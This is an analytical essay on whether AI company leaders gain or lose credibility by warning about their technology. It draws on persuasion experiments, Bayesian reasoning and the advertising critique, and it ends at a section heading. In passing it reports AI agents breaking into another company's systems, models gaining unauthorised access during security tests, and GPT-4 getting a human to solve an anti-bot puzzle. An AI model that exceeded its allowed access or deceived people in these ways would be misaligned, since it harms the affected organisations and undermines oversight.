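# Do AI developers gain or lose credibility by warning about their own technology?

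## What the AI companies' leaders have said, and what credibility means

The people who run the leading AI companies have warned the public for years that their technology could do catastrophic harm. Some listeners take the warning more seriously because it comes from the builders, while others see the builders as salesmen, lobbyists or hypocrites. The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) called within hours of one another for AI development to slow down.

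### The statements of September 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay posted on 12 September 2026, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar faults could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

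Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In practice, this means offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of executives' positions. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own, and its evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver because some of these agreements could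 breach competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting where their interests align, such as on a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, added more specific requests the same day. In a post quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), she asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to pass a national law that requires testing of frontier models, with the power to stop unsafe ones.

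Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown rather than a stop. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He added that a coordinated slowdown would give the labs this time without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. That claim is relevant to judging his motives, because if the plan worked as he described, Anthropic would give up some speed but keep its place in the market.

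Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied within hours on the social network X: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (post reproduced in full in Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Over the next two days he described "two ways AI progress could go very badly": people could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). He gave "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example (The News International, *‘AI could go very wrong’*, 2026). This is an odd remark from the head of a lab, because it gives the public a reason to be wary of his own company as well as its rivals.

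Altman and Amodei differed slightly on remedies. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety rules, but he saw no need for the labs to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. He too ruled out a halt, but wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he conceded the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile. A day later, he told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that people can monitor and control the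 system.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right" and backed the call without adding a plan. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity. According to Berkowitz, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

Days before the chief executives spoke, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, Nolan reported. Coxon and Amodei warned of much the same danger, but Coxon had left the work and blamed the companies for how they did it, while Amodei runs one of them.

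### Earlier warnings, and the firms that have mostly not warned

Musk's public warnings go back furthest. In 2014 he posted that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) noted that he pointed back to that post in September 2026. Altman's best-known phrase dates from January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he said that if AI went badly, it would be "lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023) put the phrase in the headline of *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*.

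In May 2023 a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ABC11 reported that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and Altman. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. The leaders of three direct competitors had made the same claim about their own product. The short text made this easier because it committed them to no policy, date or probability.

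Amodei has been more willing than most to give numbers. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. That September he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25 percent. The Washington Times (2026) described this figure as covering loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse together. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well.

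Altman has been less consistent. In August 2026, a month before he wrote that AI could go very badly, he expressed regret for making the technology seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. By 30 November he was asking for limits on how far AI systems may exceed people in intelligence, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Hours earlier, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September essay. He proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and repeated that he considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

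Anyone who asks whether people believe "the warning" has to specify which of these they mean. The botnet forecast is for roughly March to September 2027 and the jobs forecast is for 2026 to 2030, so each can be checked once its period ends. The extinction statement has no time limit, and no ordinary run of events could refute it. A listener can reasonably accept one of the three and reject the others.

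The heads of Meta, Amazon and Apple did not sign the extinction statement and have seldom talked about catastrophe. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked the warnings. He told CBS News that predictions of human extinction within a few years are irresponsible and have no basis in science (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026)). He also put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and said that executives who warn of one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026)). Nvidia sells the chips on which many labs train their models, and a slowdown could reduce its sales, so people who question the motives behind warnings have as much reason to question the motives behind reassurances like his.

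### Four things that credibility can mean

Whether these men have gained or lost credibility depends on which of four things the word means. Belief in the warning is how likely the audience thinks the danger is to be real. Trust in the warner is how honest the audience thinks the speaker is, and how far it thinks he can be relied on to handle the danger. Inferred motive is why the audience thinks the speaker gave the warning. Influence on policy is the warning's effect on what legislators and officials do.

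The four can move in different directions in the same person. An imagined reader, Marta, who runs a small hospital's pharmacy, finishes Amodei's essay more worried than she began. She reasons that he sees the systems before the public does, so if he is afraid of what they might do next year, there is probably something to fear. She also trusts him less than before, because he had written about these risks for years and kept building, and she would not leave a pharmacist in charge of controlled drugs just because he was frank about how many had gone missing.

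Marta believes in the danger more and trusts him less, both because he built the technology. That makes him well informed about the danger and also partly responsible for it. Her views are consistent, and polls taken after the September statements suggest that many people share them. She thinks he means what he wrote, but she doubts he can be relied on to handle the danger, so an assurance of his sincerity would not reduce her distrust. She would like her senator to vote for a testing law but would not like Anthropic to draft it.

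If a pollster asked Marta whether she finds Amodei credible, her answer would leave out most of what she thinks. Anthropic might wrongly take a yes as confidence in the company, and Huang might wrongly take a no as agreement that the danger is imaginary.

Influence on policy is the hardest of the four to judge, because officials rarely say whose warning influenced them. Amodei observed in November that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed in September. His essay may have contributed to that, but so may Coxon's resignation or the Hugging Face incident itself. A government can also adopt a proposal without thinking any better of the person who made it.

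### Two kinds of suspicion, and four readings

Social psychologists who study persuasion distinguish two suspicions that may lead listeners to discount what a speaker tells them. The first, reporting bias, is that the speaker knows the truth but is unwilling to tell it. A listener would suspect Amodei of this if they thought he privately considered the botnet forecast far-fetched and published it to impress investors. The second, knowledge bias, is that the speaker's background has distorted what he or she knows. A listener would suspect Amodei of this if they thought he was honest but had spent so many years among people who fear AI that he could no longer judge the odds.

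Huang's talk of ulterior reasons is a charge of reporting bias. His complaint that the predictions lack a scientific basis is closer to a charge of knowledge bias, since a person can hold an unscientific belief in good faith. Outside evaluators who can publish what they find inside a lab should ease the suspicion of reporting bias, because the public no longer has to rely on the company's own account. They would do less about the suspicion of knowledge bias if they come from the same small professional world as the people they evaluate and share its assumptions.

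Amodei wrote in the September essay that Anthropic's advocacy "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Commentators explain the warnings in four main ways, which can overlap. Some treat a warning as a statement against interest, one the audience expects to harm the speaker, and say it deserves belief because a company has little reason to frighten its own customers without cause. Others see advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and the labs use that power to attract customers and investors. A third group sees a bid for regulatory capture, in which the leading labs use public alarm to obtain rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller or more open competitors cannot. The fourth explanation is that the leaders are sincerely afraid, but lose the trust their candour might have earned because they keep building what they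 fear.

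## The case that a warning against one's own product is believable

A seller who lies usually wants to win customers or escape blame. When he says something likely to frighten customers away, those motives are missing, and the simplest explanation is that he believes it. On this argument, Amodei's forecast of a destructive botnet deserves more weight than any boast about what Anthropic's models can do. It also deserves more weight than the same forecast from a campaigner, who sees less of the technology and loses nothing by raising the alarm.

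American courts use similar reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay (a report of what someone said outside court), but federal rules make an exception if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so contrary to his financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. Confessions often mix admissions with remarks that shift blame to others, and in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts that hurt the speaker.

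The AI leaders' statements are mixed in the same way. In his September essay, Amodei admits that systems of the kind he builds could do enormous damage within a year, but he also argues that the labs could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage. The argument from self-interest supports the admission, but not the claim about commercial advantage or Anthropic's request that the government block sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of the company's competitors.

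The psychologist Harold Kelley argued that listeners who see a motive for a statement are less inclined to think the facts prompted it, an effect he called discounting. A Lumen Learning textbook gives the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers. Kelley used the term augmentation for the opposite effect, in which listeners see pressure against a statement and infer that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome it. The same statement should therefore be more persuasive when it comes from someone it hurts, and psychologists have tested this since the 1960s.

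### Experiments on speakers who argue against their interests

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the best-known early test in 1966. They gave students an interview in which a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

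The criminal lost nothing by giving this interview, since it would not have lengthened his sentence. The readers responded to an apparent conflict between his words and his interests, but they could not check whether the interview had actually harmed him. They were also judging only his argument, not his reliability.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated the two suspicions, reporting bias and knowledge bias. In their experiment, as described in Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the dispute so evenly that participants began with no preference. They then read a pro-environment campaign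 speech by a lawyer running for mayor.

Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to environmental interests, and others that he had ties to industry, which led them to expect knowledge bias. The researchers also led participants to expect reporting bias by having him speak either to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it defied the expectation, as when he defended the river despite his ties to industry or did so as a candidate speaking to the company's workers.

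When the candidate said what participants expected, he persuaded them less. Participants thought he was insincere if he was pleasing his audience. If he had environmental ties, they thought he was sincere but believed his background had distorted his view of the facts.

This second result is a problem for the AI leaders because people disagree about what to expect from them. People who think of Amodei as the head of a large company expect reassurance, so a warning from him surprises them and carries more weight. Those who think of him as someone who has worried about AI for years already expect a warning, and may find him sincere without being persuaded. Repetition should push more people into the second group. By September 2026, after years of such statements, many people expected AI executives to warn about AI. By the same logic, a warning from Huang would now carry more weight than another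 one from Amodei.

Wood also ran a follow-up with 288 female psychology students, who read an interview with a fictional student, Jim H. He argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. Most of them had first read an interview in which he either defended or rejected unlimited free speech, so that his view on pornography either fitted his general outlook or clashed with it. When it clashed, readers rated him as less biased and attributed his position more to the factual evidence. They found him equally sincere either way.

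The thesis contradicts itself on whether Jim H. also changed more minds when he surprised people. The results section reports more opinion change when he confirmed expectations, but the discussion reports more when he defied them. The overall difference was only marginally significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surprise makes a speaker look less biased, but not that it makes him more persuasive.

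Readers of the surprising message also remembered fewer of its arguments. Wood suggests that once they had decided the speaker was unbiased, they felt less need to examine his reasons. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite on topics that mattered more to the students, such as their future job market. If AI warnings work as Jim H.'s interview did, some people will accept the botnet forecast because of who made it, without asking whether it is a good one.

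The wider research up to 1978 mostly supports the effect. Wood lists nine studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest or impartial and were more persuasive. The exceptions include a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one people had no expectations about.

### Trust in politicians, and a rumour about health care

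These experiments mainly concern belief in a message, while Combs and Keller (2010) studied trust in the person who delivers it. In three studies, participants saw political material in which a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more typical, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Participants rated the candidate who praised an opponent as more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him, regardless of his party.

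Combs and Keller's result is encouraging for AI executives who hope that candour will win trust, but it applies to them only loosely. A politician who praises a rival appears generous and admits no fault, whereas an executive who warns about his product appears frank but also tells the public that he is making something dangerous. The result is closer to Altman's public agreement with Amodei, his direct competitor, than to what they agreed on.

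Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, tested the idea on an ongoing controversy with a larger and more varied sample. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care reform spread a false rumour that officials on "death panels" would decide who deserved treatment, and that elderly patients would have to discuss options including euthanasia. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) reports experiments on whether a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, could correct the rumour better than a Democrat or a non-partisan body.

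In May 2010 Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. A control group read no story. A second group read only the rumour, in quotations from opponents of the law. A third read the rumour and a correction that quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The last two groups read all of that plus a politician's denial, from the Republican senator John Isakson in one group and the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer in the other. Berinsky then asked everyone whether the law required elderly patients to attend such meetings. About a week later he asked again, this time only some of those who had passed two attention checks.

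| What people read | Rejected the rumour: full sample | Careful readers | Careful readers who also answered a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican's denial | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat's denial | 54% | 60% | 53% |

In the full sample all three corrections worked, and Berinsky found no significant difference between them. The Republican's correction did better only among careful readers, where it led each of the other two by nine points. Its lead over the non-partisan correction was marginally significant (p = 0.068), and its lead over the Democrat's was not significant (p = 0.147). A week later the differences between the groups were no longer significant, although people who had read the Republican's denial still rejected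 the rumor more often than those who had read the other corrections.

Among careful readers, Democrats as well as Republicans responded most to the Republican's denial, so people were not simply following their own side's politicians. In a separate survey, Berinsky found that people considered the two men's denials about equally strong. Careful readers' support for the law followed a similar pattern, at 48 percent after the Republican's denial and 37 percent after the Democrat's. The surprising speaker may therefore have influenced opinions about policy as well as beliefs about fact.

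Isakson had a personal stake in denying the rumour, however, because it distorted provisions he had helped draft. Although his denial went against his party, a reader who knew this could have seen it as partly self-serving, much as people suspect an AI company that asks for rules it has helped to write.

Berinsky also found evidence that repeating a rumour makes people less likely to reject it. In a further experiment in October 2010, he had some people answer extra questions that repeated lines from the rumour. Among those who had read no correction, 42 percent rejected the rumour with the extra questions and 54 percent without them, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. He attributes this to fluency, the ease with which people process a familiar claim, which they can mistake for a sign of truth. If belief in AI danger rises after months of headlines, part of the rise may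 come from hearing the claim repeatedly, whoever makes it. A poll that tracks belief over time cannot separate this effect from the special credibility of an insider.

### Why an enthusiast's doubts are informative

Berinsky's prediction agrees with an older theory. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. The model shows that an adviser with a known leaning can be more useful than a neutral one, because his advice is more informative when it goes against that leaning.

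Suppose an adviser studies a project and privately scores its danger from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. He then tells the decision maker only "go ahead" or "stop". A neutral adviser says "stop" at 6 or above, so the danger averages 8 when he says it. An enthusiast says "stop" only at 9 or 10, so the average is 9.5. The enthusiast's "go ahead" is much less useful, since he says it for every score from 1 to 8.

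Suppose the decision maker also favours the project and would give it up only if he expected a danger above 8. The neutral adviser's "stop" would not change his mind, but the enthusiast's would, so he has good reason to consult someone who shares his leaning. Calvert showed that this preference can arise even if biased advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. She argued that leaders can learn from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation about harms that a neutral adviser could not reveal, and that this matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

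By this reasoning, a senator who wants the American AI industry to grow should learn more from a lab chief's warning than from a lifelong technology critic's. But the September statements only partly fit the model. Amodei and Altman asked only for a slower pace, which an enthusiast might recommend if the danger were moderate. The senator would also have to be confident that both men lean towards building AI. Their companies' business suggests that they do, but Amodei's long record of writing about risk is evidence against it in his case.

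The advisers in this example are also honest, meaning each gives the verdict his score calls for. The inference fails if an adviser benefits from saying "stop" regardless of his score.

### Costly signals, cheap talk and a worked example

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can verify. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver that the road ahead is flooded. When their interests conflict, the listener needs a costly signal, an act or statement requiring a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to make. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, a degree can show that someone is able even if the course taught nothing useful, because able students find degrees easier to earn.

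For a warning to be evidence of sincerity, the gain from being believed has to be greater than what a sincere executive loses by giving the warning and smaller than what an insincere one loses. An essay does not meet this test, because both lose about the same by publishing it. Outside evaluators who are free to publish are a greater threat to an executive who has misdescribed his company's safety work, so Anthropic's decision to let such evaluators in is better evidence of sincerity than the essay that announced it. Support for strict rules could also be evidence of sincerity, because a sincerely worried executive would value the added safety, but only if the rules do not also enrich the companies that ask for them.

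Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Imagine a listener who puts the probability of serious danger at 0.3. She thinks that an executive would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, because a needless warning would hurt his business. In 1,000 such situations, 300 would involve real danger and produce 240 warnings, while the other 700 would produce 70 false alarms. When she hears a warning, the probability that the danger is real is

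0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose that warning also has benefits, perhaps attracting investors or helpful laws, so that the executive would warn with probability 0.6 even without any danger. The 700 safe situations then produce 420 false alarms, and her estimate becomes 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36. The executive gives the same warning in both cases and may be equally well informed, but the warning more than doubles her estimate in the first case and raises it only slightly in the second.

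Most listeners do not know whether a speaker profits from warning about AI. If a listener thinks there is an even chance that he does, a warning raises her estimate of the danger from 0.3 to about 0.49. Speakers who profit from warning do it more often, so the probability that he is one of them also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.68. She can therefore become more worried about AI and more suspicious of the speaker without making any error in her reasoning.

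Some listeners might even become less worried. If the listener thought that companies talk about danger mainly when their products are disappointing, and would warn with probability 0.9 when there was no danger, her estimate would fall slightly, to 0.28. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) studied a similar reversal in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion. Other researchers had attributed this to wishful thinking, but the paper describes conditions in which a rational voter could respond the same way.

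The model also applies to silence. In the first version of the example, an executive who says nothing lowers the listener's estimate to about 0.09. But when a warning would seriously harm the speaker, some honest people also keep quiet. If both probabilities of warning halve, to 0.4 and 0.05, a warning still raises her estimate to 0.77, while silence lowers it only to 0.21. If speaking out would seriously harm the heads of Meta, Amazon and Apple, their near-silence about catastrophe is weak evidence that they see no danger.

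Several warnings count for more than one only if the speakers reach their views separately. Four independent warnings of the weaker kind, in which the speaker benefits from warning, would raise her estimate from 0.3 to about 0.58. But of the four labs that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, three were responding to the first. Joining in was also less risky than going first. A company that calls its product dangerous while its rivals stay quiet may lose customers to them, but if they all say it, no company stands out.

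An AI leader's warning therefore deserves extra belief to the extent that it really harms the leader's own interests and listeners can see the harm. Sensible listeners will give the warning no extra weight if they can't see the harm, and they will believe it more than they should if the harm only appears real, as with the criminal's interview.

### How well the findings apply to AI companies

None of these experiments used an AI executive as the speaker, so applying them to Amodei or Altman is an inference. Several used students, invented speakers and a single message, and measured opinions minutes later. The main exception is Berinsky's study, which used real politicians and a national sample, but the unlikely speaker's advantage there was small and uncertain. The AI leaders have been repeating their warnings for years to people who also hear from their critics.

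The experimenters also made the speaker's interests obvious. Everyone knows what a criminal wants from the courts, and a mayoral candidate who tells factory workers to put the river first is plainly taking a risk. But people disagree about whether an AI company loses or gains by calling its technology dangerous, and the argument from self-interest depends on the company losing. Advertisers sometimes admit a small fault to make the rest of their message more convincing, so a statement that seems to hurt a company can be part of its sales pitch.

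How much a warning hurts the speaker also depends on what the speaker admits. Amodei's botnet forecast concerned systems more capable than any that existed when he wrote, so a customer could believe all of it and keep paying for Claude. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face was a clearer statement against interest. It described a specific event that had already happened, and the victim could contradict the account. But the disclosure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's honesty if the company expected the break-in to become public anyway.

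Berinsky's experiment also differs from the AI case because Isakson told people that a frightening story was false, while the AI leaders tell them that one is true. A closer parallel would be a well-known critic of the labs who examined their models and said they were safer than he had feared. Warnings and reassurances from unlikely speakers may not be equally persuasive, and Berinsky did not compare them.

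General research on credibility does not fill these gaps. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility (2004)*, a review of five decades of experiments, concludes that credible speakers usually persuade better than less credible ones, but that high credibility can be a liability in some conditions. Experiments in which companies sponsor warnings about their own products are closer to the case of AI developers than experiments with criminals or politicians.

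Finally, people can learn to imitate a statement against interest. *Building trust in a counterinsurgency context* describes experiments on whether acting against one's apparent self-interest could help people win trust in conflict zones. The research began with preliminary experiments in the United States and aimed to find out whether the approach would work in other cultures of interest to the US Department of Defense. The paper treats the behaviour as a method people can adopt to seem honest. As more speakers use it for that purpose, listeners will more often hear seemingly damaging admissions from people who have nothing to admit, and each admission will be weaker evidence of honesty.

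## The case that the warnings are advertising

Some critics regard AI leaders' warnings as advertising, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors, staff and journalists. If they are right, the warnings serve the developers' interests and don't deserve the extra trust people give to statements that go against the speaker's interests. OpenAI faced this charge as early as 2019, when it delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse.

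### The critics' argument

An essayist on the website Flux wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing" for AI scientists, because they could show that their work was important by convincing the public that AI might end human existence.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, though they look like compulsory disclosures, such as the side effects in a drug commercial. The magazine suggested that a frightening card may be "the best advertising money can't buy". In its card for GPT-4, for example, OpenAI described how the model got a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots, a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has helped to spread. OpenAI left out the prompts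 and human interventions that had helped the model. The omission made GPT-4 look more capable and more dangerous than it was, as the critics would expect, but it does not show why OpenAI told the story that way.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has made this argument for years. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023), her article in Scientific American, called for regulators to study harms that AI was already doing. It accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. She still held this view in May 2026, when the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat.

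Sanders has no AI to sell, so his panel is closer to what Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Critics produce criti-hype when they accept a seller's exaggerated claims but predict disaster instead of benefits. They appear to oppose the company but reinforce its claim that the product is revolutionary. The title of Vinsel's *Hype is a weaponized form of optimism* (2022) fits ordinary hype, but criti-hype exaggerates without optimism.

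Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from the American education policy centre NEPC, summarises his later complaint that progressive researchers would rather study the newest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, than those already causing harm. Applying his term to Amodei or Altman extends his argument, because an AI executive who warns about AI is both seller and critic.

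The charge of criti-hype also depends on the claims being exaggerated. A warning about a real danger may make the product sound impressive, but people who repeat it are not spreading hype. Bender could call the scenarios imaginary more easily in 2023 than critics can now. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has told investors that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents make it harder to dismiss warnings about AI hacking as invention, though they do not establish that AI could cause human extinction.

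### Whom the warnings could attract

In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggested that talk of danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Such talk would be a good pitch to investors, though it would frighten consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a communications podcast, called the executives' warnings "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", with some audience engagement and a little ego mixed in.

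Amodei has argued that a responsible company should reach the most powerful AI first, with firm safeguards, because less careful rivals would otherwise get there ahead of it. A careful developer seems more valuable when the danger seems greater, so his warnings also advertise Anthropic. Axios noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. This shows that the warnings did not scare off investors, but not that they attracted them. Investors could also see the company's growing sales, and there are too few frontier labs to compare similar companies that warn with ones that do not.

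Paul Keary, chief executive of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives are genuinely concerned, which is a simpler explanation. Both explanations can be true, since a founder can sincerely fear AI and also notice that investors listen more closely when he talks about it. Most of the critics' evidence is about the effects of the warnings, and their claim about motive is a further inference.

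The main reply to the critics is that fear is a poor way to sell anything to the public. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26 percent viewed AI positively, a worse result than for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. In August, Altman regretted having made the technology seem "scary", which also makes more sense if the fear was bad for business.

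Axios described AI as becoming more unpopular, but one poll cannot show a decline or separate the effect of the warnings from that of, say, worries about jobs. Unpopularity also doesn't refute the advertising argument as Dowling made it, because investors and voters are different audiences. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers and distribution channels. Such a company can do well for some time while most voters dislike its product. Unpopularity is stronger evidence against the idea that the executives planned the warnings as a campaign for the general public, since such a campaign would have failed by early 2026.

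### Why admitting a fault can help a seller

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) compared two-sided messages, which admit some weakness in what they promote, with one-sided messages, which mention only strengths. Speakers who raised an objection and answered it were on average more credible and more persuasive than those who gave only their own side. Advertisers who admitted a drawback and left it unanswered gained credibility, but their advertisements were no more persuasive. Outside advertising, speakers who left an objection unanswered were less persuasive than those who never mentioned it.

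Admitting a danger could therefore make an AI executive seem more honest without winning over any customers. Amodei's September essay is closer to the kind of message that raises an objection and answers it, since he described the danger and then proposed ways to manage it. Going by O'Keefe's results, the essay should help him more than the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, which offered no remedy.

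Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found gains in credibility, and examined conditions such as how important the admitted drawback is and whether the advertiser seems to have volunteered it. Danit Ein-Gar, Baba Shiv and Zakary Tormala (2012) found that a minor flaw can even make a product more attractive when people learn of it after the product's merits and are paying little attention. They seemed to treat the flaw as a sign that the merits were real. The effect disappeared when people thought carefully.

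In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) tested advertising warnings about more than a minor flaw. In their first experiment, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a warning about the risks of smoking, and could order packs at $2 each. Some expected delivery within a day and others in three months. In another experiment, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and could order it immediately or two weeks later. The researchers also asked 76 men to rate a hair-loss drug after seeing an advertisement for it. Half of the men saw a version that mentioned weight gain as a side effect.

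| Product and measure | Timing | Advertisement without warning | Advertisement with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, average packs ordered | Delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, average packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, average packages ordered | Order right after the advertisement | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, average packages ordered | Order two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |
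| Hair-loss drug, attractiveness out of 7 | Rating right after the advertisement | 4.29 | 3.17 |
| Hair-loss drug, attractiveness out of 7 | Rating two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

The warning reduced the product's appeal at first but increased it after a delay. Steinhart and colleagues' explanation is that a warning draws attention to the side effects but also makes the advertisement seem more honest. People think about distant things in more general terms, so over time the details of the side effects matter less and the impression of honesty matters more. Men who rated the hair-loss advertisement immediately found it about equally trustworthy with and without the warning. Two weeks later, the average trust rating was 4.88 with the warning and 3.35 without it.

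A fourth experiment, with 34 men, supports the same explanation. All of them saw a warning about heart disease in an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug. Those who expected the drug to go on sale the following year were less worried about side effects, trusted the advertisement more and found the drug more attractive than those who expected it soon.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the averages suggest. The groups in the table had only 18 or 19 people each on average, and orders varied so much that a few heavy buyers could have changed the result. Several comparisons barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the immediate effect on cigarette orders narrowly missed it.

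### Whether "this may kill everyone" resembles a small flaw

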